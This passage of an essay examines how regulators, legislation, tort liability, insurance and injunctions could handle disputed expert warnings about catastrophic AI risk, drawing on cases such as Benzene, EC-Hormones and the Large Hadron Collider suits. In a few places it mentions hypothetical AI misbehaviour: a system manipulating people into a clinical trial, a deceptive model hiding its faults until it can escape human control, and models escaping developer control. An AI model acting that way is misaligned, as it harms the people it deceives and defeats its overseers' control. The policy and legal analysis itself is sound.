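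Elected bodies have the best claim to make that judgment, because citizens can vote out their members and laws routinely bind people who disagree with them. But they also have serious weaknesses. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people disengage from risks that seem remote, which leaves public debate weakest where the stakes are highest. It recommends deliberative polls, in which members of the public learn about a question and discuss it before giving their opinion. It also proposes using AI to summarise what participants say, although an AI company's own model would be an awkward choice on this subject.

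No national legislature can represent everyone a catastrophe might kill. A vote in Congress may give an American developer democratic authority at home, but people in India or Brazil have no say in it. An international body could represent more of the people at risk, but it would decide more slowly and be more distant from voters.

A developer also should not treat the absence of a law as the public's permission, because a legislature that has never considered a danger has not accepted it on the public's behalf. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) found that existing regulation dealt with particular harms, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, and did not address AI as an existential threat.

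## What legislators and regulators may do on a minority's evidence

Legislators have begun to fill that gap, and they can act on weaker evidence than a claimant needs in court. A court that finds a developer negligent makes one company pay for a past decision, so it should be reasonably sure that the company did something wrong. A regulator makes rules for future decisions without having to find any company at fault, and it can relax a rule that proves too cautious.

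A rule also spreads the cost of precautions. If every developer had to run the same tests, none would fall behind rivals bound by the same rule, and all could pass some of the cost on to customers.

Regulators also answer, through elected politicians, to the people who bear the risk and to those who would lose from a delay. American legislators have relied on these advantages for decades. Davis writes in *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law* that the clean air and clean water laws of 1970 and 1972 let agencies act on findings made "at the very frontiers of scientific inquiry". But judges review what agencies do, and two rulings on cancer indicate how much evidence a government needs.

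### The Benzene case

Benzene is used in motor fuel, solvents and pesticides, and heavy exposure to it causes leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut its limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1 part per million. The industry challenged the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case.

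OSHA had very little evidence that benzene caused harm at or below 10 parts per million. Only one study, by Dow Chemical, suggested a higher risk of leukaemia at such levels. Three of 594 workers had died of the disease, compared with an expected 0.2. The study did not present this as proof, because the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and none of the workers exposed to much more benzene had died of leukaemia. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years.

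OSHA relied instead on a general policy. It presumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and it set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet. OSHA estimated that companies would have to invest about $266 million and spend up to $205 million more in the first year to reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

Five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the limit, but they did not all agree on why. Justice Stevens, joined by three others in his main reasoning, held that OSHA must first find that a workplace poses a *significant risk*. He wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, since few people call driving or breathing city air unsafe. He objected that under OSHA's policy, evidence that a substance probably caused cancer at high doses would justify regulating even the smallest exposure, however many experts considered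 the risk insignificant.

In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the existing limit more likely than not presented a significant risk, which is much easier than showing that a worker will probably get cancer. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one in a thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions supported by "a body of reputable scientific thought" and risk protecting workers too much rather than too little.

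This somewhat resembles the *Bolam* test, because a reputable body of opinion protects an agency that acts on a warning most experts might reject. But the experts' support justifies only the agency's assumptions. OSHA still had to use those assumptions to show that the risk at 10 parts per million was significant, and it had not tried.

OSHA later met the test. According to *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* (1986), a summary by the environmental law service ELR, a federal appeals court upheld the agency's long-term exposure limit for the gas ethylene oxide. The court also found that OSHA had not justified omitting a short-term limit, so an agency may have to defend a refusal to act as well. Stevens had left open whether OSHA must weigh costs against benefits. A year after his opinion, in a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a standard that OSHA had set without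 doing so.

### The *EC–Hormones* case

International trade law requires less of a government in one respect. In the 1980s the European Communities, later part of the European Union, banned the use of certain hormones to fatten cattle and the import of meat from cattle treated with them. The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets a country choose stricter protection than international standards provide, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment.

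The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in these disputes, ruled in 1998 that a risk assessment does not have to adopt the majority's view. It said that most governments usually follow mainstream science, but that "equally responsible and representative governments" may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from qualified and respected sources, especially if the danger is life-threatening and appears imminent. It was more lenient than Stevens in rejecting any minimum size of risk, but it excluded the purely theoretical doubt that remains because science can never prove a substance harmless.

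It is enough that an assessment reasonably supports the ban, even if the government did not make the assessment itself or consider it when adopting the ban. The majority in *Adams* took a similar approach when judging the council, which had never thought about its window locks.

The Europeans nevertheless lost, because their evidence did not concern the danger they were regulating. The studies of hormone residues in meat found that five of the six hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. There was almost no evidence about the sixth. Other reports showed that these kinds of hormones could cause cancer, but they did not examine the small amounts left in meat from treated cattle.

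One scientist, Dr Lucier, did put a figure on that risk. He told the panel that first heard the dispute that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body noted that this could mean up to 371 cancers in a European Union of 371 million people (although his figure was for women only). But Lucier had not studied residues in meat himself, and the Appellate Body held that his opinion alone could not outweigh the studies that had examined them.

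The Europeans' argument about misuse was better. They argued that even if the hormones were safe when farmers followed the rules, some farmers would break the rules and inspectors would not catch them all. The Appellate Body agreed that a government may take this into account, because the relevant risk is the one "in the real world where people live and work and die". But the Europeans had not assessed that risk. The best study they submitted offered a framework for analysing it but did not investigate what happened on farms or at borders.

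In *United States* (2008), a sequel to the dispute, the WTO Appellate Body explained more fully when a government may act on a minority view. The view must come from a respected and qualified source and be rigorous enough to count as reputable science, and the government's reasoning from it must be coherent. The Appellate Body also set aside the lower panel's findings, partly because two of the experts advising the panel had taken part in the international assessments that the Europeans were disputing. An AI regulator should likewise not ask experts who helped produce the majority view to judge the minority's.

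### What an AI regulator would have to show

Neither ruling would govern an AI law directly. The Benzene case interprets one workplace safety statute, and the WTO agreement covers food, animals and plants. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, when it lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*.

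By analogy, though, a regulator could act on the estimate of the 20 worried experts in the invented example if they were reputable and had evidence about the kind of model it wanted to regulate. A researcher's estimate of the risk from AI in general over the next decade would resemble the general cancer studies in *EC–Hormones*. Tests showing that comparable models hide dangerous behaviour would be much closer to the studies the Europeans lacked. If the fear was misuse, the regulator would want evidence of how often people get past the safeguards in practice.

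An American regulator would also have to decide whether the risk must be significant for each person or for the population as a whole. Stevens's examples give the odds for one person. If the victims could be anyone on Earth, each person's risk is far below his one in a thousand, even on the minority's estimate, although total expected deaths are large. Congress could settle this by defining significant risk by total expected deaths. Clear wording has mattered more since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

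### Reasonable care in California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have written much of the law of negligence into AI regulation. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep these models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not have released a model while an unreasonable risk remained, and they would have had to be able to shut it down completely.

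The bill listed four things for a court to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models
- how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

None of these was conclusive. A developer could therefore have cited its competitors' practices as evidence but not as a complete defense, much as in *The T.J. Hooper*. The bill did not require anyone to answer dissenting experts, but a developer that knew of a serious warning and never asked about the reasons for it would have had trouble satisfying the last item.

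Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, so it might miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI was developing. But he also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so his veto is poor evidence that legislators must wait for experts to agree.

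### Laws that rely on published safety plans

Later laws mostly require developers to write down what care they will take. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed the states' attempts to regulate.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. In it, the developer must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it controls risks from using models internally. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage,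 in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047. A developer can satisfy much of the statute by keeping its own promises, even if a more careful company would have promised more.

SB 53 goes further than its predecessor on dissent, however. Employees who work on safety can report anonymously that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response, and must normally share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter. But an outsider such as Alan Dickinson, who gave the warning in the growth hormone case, would have no right to an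 answer under SB 53.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended text largely follows SB 53 and drops the prohibition. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

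The European Union goes further than either state in making a developer explain its decision. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Most of the leading American developers signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

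A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it considers acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is within that limit. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and states whether outsiders' views informed it. This is close to the explanation a judge applying *Bolitho* would want. A developer could still comply without taking outside advice on the decision, if it reported this, though it would usually have to let independent evaluators test the model.

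The AI Act also gives a minority a more official way to raise a warning. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission may then investigate. It can ultimately require a developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. But a critic outside the panel must first persuade its members to take up the warning.

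None of these laws requires a developer to answer outside experts who disagree with it.

### The federal proposals of late 2026

Congress has not enacted a law on catastrophic AI risk. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

Much of the dispute was about whether a federal law should override state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed until then but thought the suspension made it worse than nothing. The original FRONTIER Act, which two Republicans announced in July with a Democrat among its sponsors, would have set uniform national standards for audits,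 incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that had appeared by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

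| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, new liability and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

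Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Its licensing system would do most to shift the burden of proof to developers. Under negligence law, an injured person has to prove that a release was careless, but a developer that needs a licence has to satisfy the regulator before release. If the regulator shared the 20 experts' doubts, the opinion of the 80 would not be enough for the developer to release the model.

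Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which in effect could ban fully automated AI research. That requirement addresses the fear that a model will become dangerous before it is released. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If Congress enacted this without a defence of reasonable care, victims would not need to prove what a careful developer would have done.

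Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A minority that expects a disaster years from now might struggle to show that a model meets that condition. The bill has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and the other two proposals have none.

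Anthropic also drafted a bill that would let the government block a model it found to pose a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control (The Brussels Times, *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*, 2026). Safety advocates complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The thresholds specify how bad the harm must be, but a workable law also needs to specify how likely it must be. Otherwise officials could block almost any capable model, or a court might add its own requirement of significant risk, as Stevens did.

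Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### How a statute affects a negligence claim

A safety statute can settle a dispute between experts before a negligence trial begins. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required died in a collision with a car. The trial judge had let the jury decide how much the missing lights mattered. New York's highest court held that driving without them was negligence in itself unless there was an excuse, and that jurors had no power to relax a duty the legislature had imposed. If a statute required the testing in the invented example, a court following *Martin* would not let the 80 experts excuse the developer by testifying that the testing was unnecessary.

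American lawyers call this rule *negligence per se*. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, it applies if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. In some states, the violation only creates a presumption of negligence or counts as evidence of it. In England, the victim can sue for the breach of statute itself only if Parliament intended this, though the breach may also help to show a lack of reasonable care.

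The type of accident matters in England too. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner could not rely on the statute, because Parliament had required pens to prevent the spread of disease, not to stop animals from drowning. Similarly, a privacy statute would be of little use to the victims of an engineered virus.

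The claimant must also prove that the violation caused the harm. This limits the value of SB 53, because a developer that files a report late has broken the law, but an earlier report might not have prevented the harm. The claimant has a better case if the developer promised in its framework to run a certain test, skipped it, and released a model with a fault that the test would have found. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

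Complying with a statute helps a defendant but does not usually guarantee a win. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a patient who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug whose label the federal drug regulator had approved. The US Supreme Court held that the approval did not bar her state-law claim that the warning was inadequate. Congress can override state negligence law, so developers have a strong interest in how a federal AI law is worded.

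The weight given to compliance should depend on what the regulator considered. If officials had examined the 20 experts' evidence about this model and approved the release, a jury would have good reason to think the developer had been careful. Approval under an outdated standard would be much weaker evidence of care, as Lord Dyson's remarks about codes in *Baker* suggest.

### The risk of blocking useful technology

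One objection to acting on a minority's evidence is that a few unelected experts, or officials alarmed by the latest incident, could keep a valuable technology from everyone else. Officials have a personal reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them if they allow a disaster but may never notice that they delayed a cure.

The history of medicine supports both sides. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. The drug was already on sale in many countries, and it turned out to cause severe birth defects. But after Congress tightened the rules in response, critics complained that Americans had to wait years for good medicines that Europeans could already buy.

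Part of the reply is that unelected people will make the decision in any case, because without a regulator it falls to a company's executives, who profit from the release. Legislators can also limit what officials may do. They can define the harm that justifies intervention, require the agency to publish its evidence and consider the losses from delay, and give developers a quick appeal. The Benzene case is evidence that such limits work, since the court stopped an agency that had not shown the risk was significant.

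These limits are less reassuring when technology moves quickly. The Supreme Court ruled on the benzene limit more than two years after OSHA issued it, and by then an AI model would be obsolete. More drastic measures should therefore require more evidence. A credible minority's reasons could be enough for an order to disclose test results or delay a release for a few weeks of testing. An indefinite ban should require evidence about the particular model, and a temporary order should expire unless the tests give officials a reason to renew it.

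## What lawsuits can do about a catastrophe

When no regulator intervenes, a developer's main legal reason to be careful is the threat of a lawsuit. That threat is weakest for the largest disasters, even if courts apply the right standard of care.

### Why damages may not deter

A company cannot pay out more than it has. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that an accident killing a million people would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Once a possible loss is that large, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it might be.

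Suppose the developer in the invented example is worth $500 billion, and a court would certainly make it pay for any accident. If the developer gives all 100 experts' estimates equal weight, the $500 million testing programme cuts the chance of an accident by about 1 in 5,000. That reduction is worth about $2 billion to the people at risk but only about $100 million to the company, which can lose no more than it is worth. The company would therefore save money by skipping the programme, although this would be negligent under the Hand formula.

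After human extinction nobody would be left to sue, and a lesser disaster might stop the courts from working. Even a functioning court might not make the developer pay for every life. The legal scholar Eric Johnson explains in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that American law gives a dead person's estate no damages for the death itself. Relatives may be able to sue for their own losses, and the estate for suffering before death. An accident that killed whole families at once would therefore leave fewer people with a claim.

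Claimants must also prove causation, which is hard if the missing precaution would have removed only a tenth of the risk. Some contributions to a disaster are too indirect to support a lawsuit. In one of Weil's examples, a developer publishes details of its system that help competitors catch up, and a leading company responds by rushing out a product that causes harm. The victims could not plausibly sue the first developer.

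Weil also expects courts to define carelessness narrowly. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth making. A court might likewise examine a developer's safeguards without asking whether the developer should have trained the model at all, so a minority that had advised waiting would have little influence on the case. Weil may be too pessimistic about English judges, since Lord Reid was willing to say that people should not play cricket at some grounds.

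### Strict liability and near misses

Weil's first remedy is strict liability. People who blast rock with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the kind of harm that makes those activities dangerous, even if they took every reasonable precaution. If courts treated the most capable AI models the same way, the support of 80 experts would be no defence. The developer would have to decide for itself how far to believe the other 20, knowing that it would pay if they were right. Experts would still matter, because a judge would first have to decide whether the activity was abnormally dangerous, as Weil notes in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

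Strict liability does not solve the problem of bankruptcy, so Weil adds punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, cannot find enough volunteers honestly and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. Weil would make the company pay for more than their injuries, because a more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it could escape human control.

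The extra sum should reflect the catastrophe the company risked. In the interview, Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. On average, that is 100 deaths from the first danger and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million a life, the total is about $81 billion, which Weil would spread across the smaller cases that reach court.

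How well this works depends on how often near misses happen. Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe and *N* the number of near misses to expect for each catastrophe. For the developer's expected payments to match the harm it risks, each near miss must cost it *L*/*N*. If insurance covers at most *M*, the method works only for losses up to

*L* = *N* × *M*

Weil believes current policies cover at most about $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the method could therefore cover a $10 trillion loss, the figure in the invented example, but with only 10 near misses per catastrophe it would cover just $100 billion.

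The method has a useful property when experts disagree. Suppose the 20 and the 80 both accept that near misses are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes:

| | If the 20 are right | If the 80 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Near misses to expect | 10 | 0.01 |
| Punitive damages for each near miss | $10 billion | $10 billion |

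The award is the same in both columns, so the court does not have to choose between the two estimates. If the 80 are right, the developer will probably never have to pay.

But the experts might well disagree about the ratio. Those who fear a deceptive model expect few near misses, because such a model would hide its faults until it could succeed. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks, and governments may need to approve models before release.

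Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, for instance by training a model not to deceive people in the situations that usually lead to lawsuits. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He proposes setting the highest damages where preventing the small harm would also do most to prevent a catastrophe. Juries would find that hard to judge, but he thinks they need only avoid erring consistently in one direction.

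The proposal would also require changes in the law. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far those damages can exceed compensation. A near miss that caused $5 million in damage could not support a $10 billion award. A minority's warning could at least help prove recklessness, if the developer knew of it and released the model without investigating.

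### When insurers make companies safer

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance. The required amount would rise with the model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's announcement of a talk by him (2026). A company that nobody can sue has little to insure against, and Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably will not work without liability.

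Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this. Insurers can charge risky customers more, make them bear part of each loss, and refuse cover to those that ignore safety rules. Some also pay for safety research. But insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to hide information that might make them liable.

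Trout thinks insurers can contribute most where a company has few other reasons to be careful. A firm that injures its own customers loses sales, but it stands to lose less business if the victims are strangers. People also tend to neglect rare, enormous accidents. He adds that AI developers are racing for market share, often have overconfident founders, and share the benefits of safety research with rivals that did not pay for it.

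Trout does not expect insurers to correct this unless the law makes developers buy cover. He recommends requiring cover only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He would design the requirement to produce one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. A developer could not satisfy the requirement by insuring with its own subsidiary. He thinks a broad requirement with few restrictions would work less well.

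A mutual insurer would have good reason to listen to a minority's warning, because every member would help pay for the others' accidents. But its members might all be too optimistic, and it would have no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limits. Before the insurer's expenses, a $10 billion policy on the model in the invented example should cost about $100,000 on the majority's estimate and $100 million on the minority's. The $500 million testing would reduce even the larger premium by only $10 million, so neither the developer nor the insurer would save enough to justify it, although both might pay for better monitoring.

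For now, many insurers are withdrawing AI coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) adds that strict liability could hurt the people it should protect if it raises their insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection is serious for everyday injuries but weaker for disasters that nobody can insure.

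### Whether liability discourages investigation

Society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability is "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing frontier AI because it gives developers a reason not to look. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, the company has created evidence for a future claimant. Under *Baker*, it may also have to take greater precautions than a company that never checked.

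A duty to investigate credible warnings answers part of this argument. If ignoring a warning is careless, a developer cannot protect itself by staying ignorant. A dated letter or report can prove that the developer received the warning.

But the duty gives developers a reason to avoid being warned. A company might refuse outside researchers access to its models, or tell employees not to put their doubts in writing. The duty also does little to protect against a danger that only the company's own experiments could reveal.

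The rules on causation give the developer another reason not to investigate, because without an investigation a claimant lacks the best evidence that one would have found the fault. A cynical company might rather be sued for failing to check for a danger than for finding one and not fixing it. Spencer's proposal that courts resolve doubt about what an investigation would have found against the careless defendant would remove much of that advantage.

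On balance the duty helps, because without it a developer that ignored a warning could more easily plead ignorance. Strict liability would give developers a stronger reason to investigate privately, since they would have to pay for an accident whether or not they had known of the danger. But it would still discourage them from publishing their findings, which could help victims prove what had injured them.

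Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with officials or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objects to treating liability as a stopgap until such regulation arrives. He argues in his interview with Filan that governments do not know which precautions would make these models safe, and that liability puts the burden of finding out on the companies with the most expertise. The two approaches are compatible, because an inspector who does not know how to fix a danger can still require a developer to look for it.

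### Orders before any harm

A court can sometimes grant an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before anyone is hurt. Injunctions against mere carelessness are rare. Negligence normally requires an injury, and Johnson notes that people who fear an accident seldom know who will cause it.

He did find a precedent in *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946). A mining company in the mountains of Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that supported the ground near a railway. Equal numbers of experts testified that this was dangerous and that it was not. The trial judge refused to stop the mining, partly because a landslide would kill people only if a train happened to be passing. The appeals court accepted that the odds were against a disaster but reversed his decision, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever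 odds".

Taken literally, that would let a judge stop almost any activity. But the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip, so the court knew how people could die, and its main doubt was whether a train would be in the way. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe usually has to prove much more.

The most extreme request for an injunction concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a ring on the French-Swiss border in which the European laboratory CERN smashes particles together. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it from operating. They feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, a "strangelet" that would convert the planet into matter like itself, or a magnetic monopole that would set off another runaway reaction.

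Most physicists thought this was wrong, and CERN's safety group reported that there was no basis for concern. On black holes, the group relied on a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who argued that if the collider could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would already have made similar ones in white dwarfs, which are very dense stars, and destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two scientists, Otto Rössler and Rainer Plaga, disputed CERN's reassurances in papers they posted online.

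The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) without deciding who was right. The plaintiffs had relied on a statute that requires an environmental report before any major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the collider's cost, and had no vote in running it. Judge Helen Gillmor held that this involvement was not a major federal action, so she had no jurisdiction. She acknowledged that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists" but thought it belonged in politics.

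The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), upheld the dismissal for different reasons. Wagner had no standing, or right to bring the case, because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. A ruling would not have helped him either, because nobody had properly served CERN with the claim and the U.S. government did not control it. Johnson reports that a Swiss court dismissed another claim because a treaty gave CERN immunity, and that the European Court of Human Rights sent a brief email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons.

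Standing is still a serious obstacle. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge by 22 young people to presidential orders on energy (ELR, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 2026). According to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths' Climate Change Suit* (2026), the court found that their injuries were too speculative to trace to the orders and that it had no power to grant the remedy they wanted.

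Someone who sued an American AI developer would avoid some of these difficulties. The developer has no treaty immunity, a court could order it directly to delay a release, and state courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. If twenty qualified experts had a specific reason to distrust the model, that would also be good evidence of a credible threat. But outsiders may not hear of a model until its release, which is too late to stop its training. A federal court also normally requires the plaintiff to provide security for the defendant's losses in case a preliminary injunction turns out to be wrongly granted, although the judge can set a small sum.

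### Johnson's test for safety assurances

American judges can grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial, if the claimant raises serious questions and has far more to lose than the defendant. The end of the world would outweigh any delay, so the decision would depend on whether the questions were serious, but no judge could check the physics. Johnson did not think cost-benefit analysis would help. Posner had calculated that an earlier American collider would do $100 million more harm than good, after allowing for a tiny chance of extinction. Johnson made modest changes to two of Posner's guesses and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

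Johnson proposes instead that judges examine how a scientific community reached its assurance and how likely that assurance is to be wrong. The table lists his four lines of inquiry, with questions a judge might ask an AI developer.

| Possible weakness | Johnson's evidence about CERN | Questions for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable theory | Between 1999 and 2008, physicists abandoned two successive arguments that black holes were no danger. | How often has the company had to withdraw a reassurance about its models? |
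| Mistakes in the work | The final argument relied on eight stars, and the data on five of them came from a single paper. | Does the safety case depend on one test, and have outsiders repeated it? |
| Group pressure and wishful thinking | CERN had spent billions, and scientists had built careers on the project. | Did managers fix the release date before testing finished? How did they treat staff who objected? |
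| Self-interest | Every author of the two main papers on black holes had ties to CERN. | How many of the supporting experts work for the company or own its shares? |

Experts' assurances can also hide a judgment about how much danger other people should bear. In a safety review for the earlier American collider, four physicists calculated that the chance of destroying the planet was below 1 in 5,000 and wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised their reasoning, they lowered this upper bound to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what risk was acceptable.

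The method would work well on a developer that relied on the 80 experts. A judge might learn through documents and questioning that 60 of them worked for the company and that all 80 had relied on the same internal test report. The judge could then discount the experts' agreement without deciding whether the chance of an accident was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

But a weak assurance does not prove a danger. Almost every new technology depends on recent theory and on experts with a stake in it. Johnson thought a disaster at CERN very unlikely, and the collider has run for years without one. He also worried that if judges stopped every project too complex for them to understand, frivolous objectors could halt any difficult research. A judge should therefore ask the same four questions about the minority, and require a plausible explanation of how this particular model could cause the harm.

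If the developer's assurance is weak and the minority's account is plausible, the judge should order an independent check before considering a ban. Johnson cites the physicist Francesco Calogero, who suggested appointing one team to assess an experiment as objectively as possible and another to try to prove it dangerous. In the invented example, a judge could forbid the developer to publish the model's weights until two such teams had repeated the main tests and questioned both groups of experts, because the developer could never recall the weights once they were published. The order would end if the teams found that the 80 experts had answered the objections of the other 20.
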